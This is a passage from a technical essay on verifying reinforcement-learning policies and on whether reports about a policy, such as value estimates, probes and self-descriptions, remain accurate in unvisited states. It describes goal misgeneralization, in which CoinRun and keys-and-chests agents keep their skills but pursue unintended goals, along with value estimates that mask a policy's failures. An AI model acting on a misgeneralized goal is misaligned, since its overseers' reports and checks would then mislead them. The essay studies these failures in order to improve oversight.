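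*Closed-loop reachability analysis* extends bound propagation over time. It starts with a set of allowed starting states and bounds the actions the policy could take in them. It then uses the model of the environment to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets contains a crash state within 50 steps, no flight from those starts can crash in that time. The sets can also rule out a suspicious counterexample, because the policy can't reach a state outside all of them within those 50 steps. A state inside one of the sets may still be unreachable, since the sets can include states the policy can't reach.

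This excess grows with every step. For example, suppose aPolicy moves a craft at position $s$ by $-s/2$, halving its distance from the pad at each step. If the craft starts between −1 and 1, its next position must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Plain intervals give a move between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding that to the starting range gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the interval bound is about ±58, while the true limit is about ±0.001. Carrying linear functions through the calculation fixes this example, because $s - s/2$ simplifies to $s/2$, but for a real network it only slows the growth. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues as representative of this approach. Its bounds still loosen over longer horizons, and it has to divide the starting region into many parts to compensate.

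A *barrier certificate* avoids following the flight at all. It is a function $B$ on states with three properties, where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under the policy:

- $B(s) \leq 0$ for every allowed starting state,
- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state,
- if $B(s) \leq 0$, then $B(s') \leq 0$.

A flight starts where $B$ is at most 0, and no step can take it to where $B$ is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts. The third property concerns a single step, so a step-wise tool can check it by searching for a state that violates it.

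Someone has to find $B$ first, and in reinforcement learning it is often another trained network. Until someone verifies it, that network is only a report on the policy's safety. If a solver proves the three properties for the policy's actual network, the conclusion is as exact as any other proof about that network and the model of its environment. The 2026 competition had 12 questions of this type. Each combined a learned certificate, a policy and a model of the environment in one network, and covered the entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, with proofs for six and counterexamples for the other six. But these tasks had only two to six state variables, and a counterexample doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, since a different $B$ might have worked.

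A proof may not hold for a real system if it relies on an inaccurate model of that system. Another set of 80 questions in the competition concerned the stability of a small flying craft under a neural network controller. To keep the questions manageable, the organisers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN answered all 80, but its answers hold for the imitation. A real craft could behave differently, especially in states where the imitation had little training data.

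Some requirements involve more than avoiding a crash. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is in use, and visit the break room at least once. *Temporal logic* can express this in one line, using operators for "always" and "eventually". A model checker then combines a simplified, discrete model of the system with a small machine that tracks the requirement, and explores every possible run of the model. Marzari and colleagues warn that this combination can be exponentially larger than the original system. They also note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks yet, so there are no figures like the competition's for comparing its tools.

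### Images and text

The lander's designer can describe a region in one line, such as "position above 0.25, legs off the ground". But if the policy takes camera images as input, nobody can write down which arrays of pixels are pictures of a runway. People usually work around this by taking one real image and allowing every pixel to change slightly. The transformer questions in the competition allowed changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof of this kind covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them are the original picture with faint noise, so the proof doesn't cover the same runway in the rain.

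A better approach, where possible, is to put a trained image generator in front of the policy. One benchmark in the competition used a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the image the controller sees. The tool then has to search only four input variables, and nine tools answered all 60 questions. However, the proof then depends on a second learned function, the generator, and doesn't cover conditions the generator never produces, which might include glare on wet tarmac.

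Text is harder still, because sentences don't vary continuously. The competition's safeNLP benchmark first uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Its creators generated variants of a sentence by changing letters and words and having another language model rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variants' numbers. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or to find a point where it doesn't. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But there may be no sentence that corresponds to a counterexample. A real rephrasing could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't hold. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that produced its inputs.

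### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the computer that runs the policy rounds almost every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. So $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A network adds many products, and different hardware may add them in a different order. This usually changes the outputs only slightly, but it can change the action when two outputs are nearly equal.

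Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of this. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove that a region contained no bad input while another found a bad input just outside it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and a specified version of a standard program for running networks had to reproduce the bad output. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result against a tool that had claimed a proof. They concede that the standard program rounds too, so the verdict on the closest cases depends on the software.

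Running the deployed network on a reported counterexample still shows whether it is false, but this check can't expose a false proof. PyRAT's developers say that the tool, which came third, computes bounds that remain valid under rounding on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for the graphics processors it uses for large networks. Another safeguard is to prove that the safe action's output leads by more than rounding could change, though the tool then can't certify regions where the policy acts correctly by a narrower lead.

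Ordinary bugs may be a bigger risk than rounding. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They counted one such answer from α,β-CROWN and none from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck's clean record on these questions is encouraging but doesn't prove that its code is correct. In the long run, the organisers would like every tool to supply checkable proofs, as dReal can.

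### Policies with a memory

All of these methods assume that the current input determines the action. A *recurrent* policy's action also depends on its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as memory. Two robots running the same policy can act differently in the same square with the same sensor readings because they arrived by different routes. To ask what such a policy would do in a square, we have to specify which hidden states to consider.

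Most combinations of numbers in a hidden state could not arise on any route. If two numbers each range from 0 to 1, interval bounds allow both to be 1 at once, even if that never happens. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters for robots that learned to cross small grids without hitting obstacles. Their method, RNN-ProVe, records which hidden states occurred in each square during training, then trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that could occur in a given square. To test a square, it draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and runs the policy on each.

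On a 4×4 grid, an exact calculation found that the policy chose a colliding action for 1.44% of the possible memories. Sampling random hidden states without the classifier gave an estimate of 23.87%, so nearly all of those apparent failures came from memories the robot could never have. With the classifier, the estimate was 1.42% and took 0.03 seconds, compared with 223 seconds for the exact calculation. On a 16×16 grid, the exact calculation didn't finish within 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe gave an estimate of 0.79%.

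These estimates come with a statistical guarantee. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, the sampling step needs

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

accepted hidden states, and the classifier needs its own test set and error allowance. For the 16×16 grid, the total margin was 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence. This is more than three times the estimate itself, so the true rate could be zero or above 3%. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many samples, and Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare failures become expensive to measure. The method also works only on tasks with a finite list of states and observations.

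The margin also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the randomly drawn hidden states as it was on its test set, an assumption that matters more for unfamiliar situations. The classifier learned what is possible from the histories that came up in training. If the deployed robot gets into a situation that training never produced, the classifier may label its hidden state impossible, and RNN-ProVe would discard that state before running the policy. Marzari and Marchesini note that their guarantees depend on how well training covered the possible histories. On the 4×4 grid, they could check this coverage against the exact answer, and it was good. On the larger grids, they had no exact list of possible memories to compare with.

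## What does training settle about a network in unvisited states?

The classifier in RNN-ProVe used the histories that came up in training to learn which memories are possible, and every other report about a policy depends on its training data in a similar way. Training adjusts a report until it matches the policy's behaviour in the visited states, but never compares the two anywhere else. Whether they match in unvisited states depends on factors such as the initial weights of both networks and how networks of their kind extrapolate.

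### Many functions fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different functions that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which function it returns.

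One of their examples is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

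D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the seed. All were close to 75.9% accurate on ordinary test photos. They then compared the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. For the kinds of object that appear in both sets, two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of the ordinary photos and 50.9% of the ObjectNet photos. Copies of a larger classifier trained on far more images disagreed less often, on 9.4% and 25.3% respectively, but their rate of disagreement still more than doubled on ObjectNet.

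If we treat one copy as the policy and another as a report on it, the report is right about three quarters of the time on familiar photos and half the time on unfamiliar ones. This is a somewhat harsh test of reports, because nobody trained the copies to predict each other, and most of their answers on ObjectNet were wrong, which leaves many ways to disagree. But the problem also affects a more typical kind of report, a model's confidence in its own answers. D'Amour and colleagues compared two eye-scan classifiers that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. For the four types of camera used in training, the two models' confidence matched their accuracy about equally well. For a fifth type, the relationship between confidence and accuracy differed greatly between the models.

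*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that for any finite range of training inputs, infinitely many processes agree to any chosen tolerance inside the range and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Its example is the sine function and a polynomial approximation of it. The sine and its Taylor polynomial of degree nine differ by at most about 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

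Language models may be a partial exception. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured throughout training how much next-word probabilities differed between models with different seeds. The probabilities drifted apart, and came back together only in the larger models. But agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, as we would expect if training settles less where there is less data.

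More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a coffee-making robot whose work surface was always clear during training. If a vase is now on the surface, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three. The data therefore doesn't settle what the robot should do, what it will do, or what a report will predict. But once training is over, the policy is a fixed function, so a forward pass on a state with a vase in it gives the robot's action, however arbitrary. The report's prediction is also arbitrary, and nothing ensures that it matches the action.

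### A report that fails beyond x = 2.75

A very small network is enough to show how this happens. The state is a single number $x$, and the policy goes right if its output is positive and left if it is negative. Training has produced

$$b(x) = \text{relu}(x) - 0.5 - 3\,\text{relu}(x-2),$$

where relu$(z)$ is the larger of 0 and $z$. A second network, trained to predict the policy's action, has ended up as

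$$r(x) = \text{relu}(x) - 0.5.$$

The visited states run from 0 to 1. On this range $x - 2$ is negative, so the last term of $b$ is 0 and the two functions are equal. The report is correct for every visited state, so no test on those states could find an error in it.

The −3 is left over from before training. Write the last term as $w\,\text{relu}(x-2)$ and let $L$ be the training loss. The gradient, which determines how training changes $w$, is

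$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\cdot \text{relu}(x-2) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The same is true of the 2 inside the unit, since changing it slightly has no effect while the unit is off. Both numbers therefore keep their random initial values, and the policy's behaviour beyond $x = 2$ depends on them.

The standard conversion $1/(1+e^{-r})$ turns the report's output into a probability that the policy will go right:

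| $x$ | $b(x)$ | What the policy does | $r(x)$ | Reported chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | goes left | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | goes right | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.5 | goes right | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | −0.5 | goes left | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | −14.5 | goes left | 9.5 | 99.99% |

Beyond $x = 2$ the policy's output is $5.5 - 2x$, which is negative when $x$ exceeds 2.75. Past that point the report is always wrong, and its confidence is far higher than in the visited states, where it never exceeded 62%.

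An exact solver can find the problem by searching for an $x$ between 0 and 10 with $b(x) < 0$ and $r(x) > 0$. It only has to check two linear pieces, one on each side of $x = 2$, and both conditions hold for every $x$ in the range above 2.75. A forward pass at $x = 3$ gives $b(3) = -0.5$, which confirms the problem there.

*Weight decay* would change this. It is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step. Weights that the task needs are pushed back up by the gradient, but nothing pushes $w$ back, so it drifts from −3 towards 0. The policy's output beyond $x = 2$ has a slope of $1 + w$, so once $w$ is above −1 the policy never turns left there, and it agrees with the report about every state. If each step shrinks the weight by one part in 100,000, this takes about 110,000 steps. (It takes about half as long if the weight inside the unit shrinks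 too.)

Weight decay removes leftovers like this one, but a preference for small weights doesn't fully determine how a network behaves in unvisited states. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with a random first layer, where training picks the smallest second-layer weights that fit the data exactly. Two such networks with different random layers had the same error on the training distribution. Yet for each network, some small shift of the inputs roughly tripled its error and hardly affected the other's.

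The example also exaggerates, because an initial weight of −3 is large. With a weight of −0.1, the policy would have kept going right. In a real network, a reversal would usually need many silent units acting together, or a unit that acquired a large weight earlier in training and then fell silent.

### A bound on disagreement

Learning theory has a guarantee for two functions that agree on one distribution and then face another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for functions with two possible outputs, such as left and right. For the policy $b$ and the report $r$, it gives

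$$\varepsilon_T(b, r) \;\leq\; \varepsilon_S(b, r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T).$$

$D_S$ is the distribution of training states and $D_T$ the distribution of new ones. $\varepsilon_S(b,r)$ is the probability that the policy and the report disagree on a training state, which we can measure, and $\varepsilon_T(b,r)$ is the same probability for a new state. $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of functions that contains both $b$ and $r$, such as everything that a network of a given size can compute. The last term measures how differently any two functions in that class can behave on the two distributions:

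$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_{x \sim D_S}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim D_T}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \Big|.$$

Here "sup" means the largest value over all pairs of functions in the class, including pairs that no training run would ever produce.

In the small example, suppose the training states are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the new states evenly from 2 to 4. The measured disagreement in training is 0. The last term, half of $d$, is set by the worst pair in the class. "Always go right" and "go right only if $x$ is below 1.5" agree on every training state and disagree on every new one, so this term is 1. The bound on the report's error rate is therefore 100%, which rules nothing out. The actual error rate is 62.5%.

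The bound is useful if the distributions overlap. If the new states run from 0 to 1.25, only a fifth of them lie outside the training range. Half of $d$ is then 0.2, and the report can be wrong about at most 20% of the new states. (In fact it is right about all of them.)

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. If a classifier from the right class separates them perfectly, the divergence is at its maximum and the bound is vacuous. Unfamiliar states are often easy to tell from familiar ones, so the bound tends to be uninformative where it is most needed.

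Estimating the divergence from samples also adds an allowance for chance, which grows with the flexibility of the class, usually measured by its VC dimension. If we use the 1,476 adjustable numbers in the lander's network as a rough stand-in for the VC dimension, and draw 100,000 states from each distribution, the allowance alone adds about 1.2 to the bound. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no error rate, even if the two distributions are identical.

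A better-known version of the theorem compares a function with the correct answers and adds a term $\lambda$, the smallest combined error any one function in the class makes on the two distributions. For a report on a policy, the correct answers are the policy's own actions. If the class includes the policy, $\lambda$ is 0. If the report has a much simpler form than the policy, perhaps no function of that form matches the policy on both distributions, and more training data won't fix that.

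The bound requires only a sample of new states, without correct answers for them. But with that sample, one can run the policy and the report on each state and count the disagreements. This takes less work than estimating the divergence and is usually far more informative.

### How networks continue beyond their data

The bound allows for the worst pair of functions in a class, but gradient descent doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the data. If the policy and the report extrapolated from their data in the same systematic way, they might agree much more often than the bound guarantees.

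Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found such a regularity in ReLU networks. Outside the training range, the networks' outputs soon follow a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof assumes one hidden layer, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the outputs outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99. A sharp turn at twice the training range, as in the small example, would therefore be unusual. But two networks can follow lines with different slopes, and the gap between their outputs then grows with distance.

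Xu and colleagues also identify a case in which a second network would match the first everywhere. If the target function is linear and the training data extends in every direction from the origin, the trained network approaches that function over the whole space as the data grows. A report on a policy with linear outputs could therefore be trustworthy far outside its data. The lander meets neither condition, because its outputs aren't linear and its leg-contact variables are always 0 or 1, so the data doesn't extend in the negative direction. When Xu and colleagues restricted the training data to some directions, errors outside that data were much larger.

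The lander's network uses tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so its outputs approach constant values far enough along any direction. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) makes a stronger claim in an informally stated proposition, which says that a tanh network converges exponentially to a constant as it approaches the border of its training data. This can't be true of every tanh network. The function $\tanh(0.1x)$ is still almost linear at $x = 1$, so the output of a network with such a unit, trained on inputs between −1 and 1, could keep changing well past the border.

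Linearity makes ReLU classifiers falsely confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that for almost every input $x$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$. Once $\alpha x$ is far enough out, the network is a single linear function, so the gaps between its outputs grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax function, which converts outputs to probabilities, turns a large gap into near-certainty. The theorem needs only the weak condition that no two outputs have identical slopes in the same linear region. It also explains the 99.99% in the table.

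The theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with a limited range, such as images, although Hein and colleagues found ways to produce overconfident answers there too. They note that weight decay reduces overconfidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to the network, in a form that provably prevents confidence in the original classes from approaching 100% far from the data. This makes a report about those distant inputs less misleading, but doesn't make it more accurate.

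Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite pattern for inputs with many variables, such as images and text. The easier it was to tell new inputs from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant. That constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without using the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues observed this drift across eight datasets and three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

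"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports that a network's output often moves toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The paper attributes this to the network's hidden layers. Trained weights respond strongly to the few directions in which training inputs vary, and unfamiliar inputs line up with those directions less well. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the constant terms dominate the output. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to fool the network.

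The two results can both be true because Hein and colleagues pushed an input outwards without limit, while Kang and colleagues studied changes such as rotation, added noise, and drawings in place of photos. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which argues that networks diverge from the true function outside their data, accepts the drift towards a constant as a counterexample. It limits its claim to networks that predict unbounded quantities and have no normalisation layers (which keep hidden activations within a fixed scale). It adds that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an obviously absurd number because it arouses less suspicion.

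If the lander fired its main engine in 30% of visited states, a report that drifts towards its average over those states would give a probability near 30% in unfamiliar states, even where the policy always fires the engine. A value estimate would drift towards the average future reward from visited states. That could help explain why Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent kept predicting reward while standing still, although other mechanisms would produce the same pattern.

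The constant depends on how the network was trained, and it affects what a policy does as well as what a report predicts. Kang and colleagues used an image-labelling task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a network that predicts the reward for each answer has constants of −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often as images become stranger. An ordinary classifier, which learns only which label is correct, almost never abstained. The two did about equally well on familiar images. Kang and colleagues left standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including the kind that trained the lander, to later research.

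### Value estimates that depend on other value estimates

A value function has an additional problem because, as in the lander's training, the target for an action is the immediate reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out that this estimate may be for an action that never appears in the data, and they call the resulting error *extrapolation error*.

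Suppose the true value of an unfamiliar action is 10 and the network's estimate is 50. With a discount of 0.99, training then makes the estimate for the previous state 39.6 points too high. Ten steps back, the error is still about 36 points. A value estimate can therefore be badly wrong even in a state the policy visited often, because training passes back the error from an unfamiliar action that comes later.

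Taking the largest output makes overestimates more likely. If each of the lander's four outputs is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low, independently of the others, then at least one is too high in 15 cases out of 16. The policy chooses the action with the inflated estimate, and the training target uses that estimate too.

Ordinary training partly corrects this overestimate, because the policy tries the overrated action, gets less reward than predicted, and the estimate falls. An agent trained on a fixed dataset never tries the action, so the error remains. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three fixed datasets: the full training history of a very exploratory agent, the experience of another agent learning at the same time, and a million steps from an expert. In all three, the new agent did much worse than the agent that collected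 the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit.

The second dataset is the most informative because both agents learned from the same experience. The agent that acted had stable value estimates, while the estimates of the agent that only watched diverged. The difference was whether the data came from the agent's own choices.

These experiments are from 2018, and methods for fixed datasets, starting with the one in the same paper, have since tried to keep the policy close to actions in the data. But even in ordinary training, the correction described in that paper reaches only the states and actions that the policy tries, so it does little for value estimates in states the policy never visits.

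### When the policy stops telling states apart

Reinforcement learning can also damage the policy network while its value function remains largely intact. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO, a widely used algorithm that usually trains two networks, an *actor* that serves as the policy and a *critic* that estimates values. They measured the *rank* of the last hidden layer, which is the number of independent directions of variation it contains. During long training, the actor's rank fell in five of six Atari games and seven of eight configurations of simulated robots.

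In several of these tasks, the collapse went so far that nearly all the units in the actor's last hidden layer output 0 for every state, which left only the constant terms. The policy then gave its actions the same, nearly even probabilities in every state, and its scores fell sharply. In the Atari game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when this happened. A report based on the critic's hidden activations could therefore describe differences between states that no longer affected the policy's actions.

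Moalla and colleagues count a ReLU unit as dead if it outputs 0 for every state in a batch of recent experience. Such a unit could still be active in a state outside the batch, like the second unit in the small example. Its weights may come from a time when the policy visited other states, so they aren't necessarily random. Their networks were fairly small and used neither normalisation layers nor weight decay, so dead units may be less common in networks that use them.

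In another experiment, the actor and critic shared all layers except the last. In two games with frequent rewards, this reduced the collapse. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's layers collapsed and caused the actor to collapse too. Sharing layers ties a report more closely to the policy, but it also lets problems in training the report damage the policy.

### When a report would carry over

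Sharing a hidden layer isn't enough to make a report reliable. In the small example, let the report read both of the policy's hidden units, with its own weight $v$ on the second:

$$r_v(x) = \text{relu}(x) - 0.5 + v\,\text{relu}(x-2).$$

During training the second unit is always 0, so $v$ gets no gradient and keeps its initial value. The report predicts the policy's action in every state only if that value happens to be −3. The shared layer contains the information needed for this prediction from $x = 2$ onwards, but training never adjusts $v$ to use it.

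A report can carry over to unvisited states if it shares the computation that produces the behaviour, from the input to the choice of action, including the parts that were inactive in training. For the small network, the report would compute $b(x)$ itself and answer "right" if $b(x)$ is positive. Whatever the second unit does at $x = 3$ then affects the action and the answer in the same way. If the report does not share this computation, its agreement with the behaviour in new states needs another explanation, such as Xu and colleagues' linear case or a verified similarity between new and visited states.

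Most reports share only part of the computation that produces the policy's behaviour. A value function may have its own network or its own last layer, and a probe reads a hidden layer but skips the layers after it. When a language model describes its own behaviour, the same weights process a different input, so parts of the network that would be active in a situation may be inactive when the model answers a question about it.

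Even with full sharing, training leaves one step unsettled if the report has to learn how to translate the policy's output into an answer. Across the visited states, $b(x)$ only ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, but at $x = 10$ it is −14.5, so a learned translator would have to extrapolate. This is much easier than extrapolating over the whole state space, since there is only one number to read and one threshold to learn. A fixed rule such as "positive means right" avoids the problem, but no such rule exists for questions about what will happen next, because the answers also depend on the environment.

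## Which failures in unfamiliar states make a policy's answers misleading?

A policy can fail in an unfamiliar state while answers about its behaviour stay accurate. For example, a value estimate close to −100 is right if the lander is about to crash. An answer is misleading when a failure changes the policy's actions or their consequences and the answer doesn't change to match. Known failures make answers misleading in different ways, so a check that exposes one can miss another.

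### When the policy loses its skill

Sometimes an agent stops doing anything sensible in a new environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a *capability generalization failure*. It is also called *capability misgeneralization*. For example, a policy might memorise a single route through a maze and move at random when it starts anywhere else.

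Langosco and colleagues tested a formal way to recognise such a failure on a 20×20 grid. They compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a mechanical rule that picks each move from what is directly in front of it. The probability that the agent was heading for a goal was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square and about 0.07 for a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

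An exact query gives the right answer here, but that answer may not be informative. A forward pass shows that the policy would go left, but someone who doesn't know what is there wouldn't recognize this as a mistake. Unless they can run the policy in a simulator and watch it get stuck, they can learn of the failure only from a report.

A value estimate can reveal a policy's incompetence if training included similar failures. The lander crashes often in its early episodes, so its network has been trained on what follows a steep tilt near the ground, but not on situations that never came up. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent kept predicting reward while standing still, so in that case the value estimate hid the incompetence.

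*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general reason why an agent's self-assessment can fail along with its skill. The agents it covers propose targets for themselves and use a learned estimator to predict whether they can reach them. An accurate estimate has to account for how the agent would get there, which depends on its capabilities in the new situation. A high estimate in an unfamiliar state is therefore weak evidence that the policy can cope, though a low one is still a reason to investigate.

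### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

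The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At test time the coin was in a random accessible place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received the reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the failure did not come from a faulty reward.

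We can't easily tell how often the agent pursued the wrong goal, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved right, with random jumps. With so many levels the gap is not due to chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The 59% success rate would therefore be a misleading measure of how often the agent was pursuing the coin, since most or all of those successes may have been accidents.

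### Why the training record fits both goals

In every training level, the coin was at the end, so "the agent goes to the coin" and "the agent goes to the end of the level" both correctly describe every successful training run. If Hayes and Shah's method had a term for the coin but none for the end wall, it would summarise these runs as the agent moving towards the coin. That summary would be wrong for a level with the coin somewhere else.

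Value estimates have the same problem. Langosco and colleagues used a discount of 0.999, so a coin that the agent will reach in 100 steps is worth

$$10 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 9.05$$

points now. During training, a network could compute this equally well from the distance to the coin or from the distance to the wall. Now suppose the agent has run past the coin and is 100 steps from the wall. If the network uses the distance to the wall, it still gives 9.05, although the agent will collect nothing.

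If the coin is moved away from the wall, a forward pass on that state correctly shows the agent moving right, away from the coin. But someone has to think of separating the coin from the wall to run that test. This is easy when there are only two features and someone already suspects a problem. If 20 features of an environment always occurred together in training, there would be 190 pairs to separate, and the policy might respond to a combination of features.

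### What the value function tracked

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which estimates values. They compared its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore gave no warning in the altered levels, where the predicted reward rose as the agent ran towards an end wall with no coin beside it.

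They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. A policy pursuing what the critic valued most, being at the wall, would have stopped there or come back. This policy's goal was instead something like "move right".

The actor and the critic shared a large convolutional network with separate layers on top, but their outputs still conflicted in the new situation. In PPO, the critic guides training but doesn't help choose actions afterwards, so the agent can act against its own value estimates indefinitely.

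The critic still provided a useful clue that something was wrong, because its output didn't depend on the coin. Anyone could have found this by comparing its output on images with and without a coin. But someone who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Too many keys

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, the agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the agent can open at most

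$$\min(k, c)$$

chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so this was always $k$, and every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the average reward was much lower than in training.

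Unlike the end of the level in CoinRun, the keys were necessary for the intended goal. A report that "the agent collects keys in order to open chests" would sound right and fit the training runs. But it wouldn't show whether the agent stops collecting keys when it has enough, because no training maze had enough.

### Can training or prediction fix this?

Langosco and colleagues sharply reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that such a small share isn't always enough. They built three grid-world tasks, including a version of keys and chests, and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one required different behaviour. In two of the tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong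 goal until that share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

Their first theorem shows how training can fail to correct a policy's goal when the levels that separate the goals are rare. If rewards are scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of levels that separate the goals, then a policy that scores nothing on those levels but is perfect on all the others loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore end with this policy if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an agent could ignore the intended goal entirely and still count as well trained. The experiments show that this failure does occur.

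Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets:

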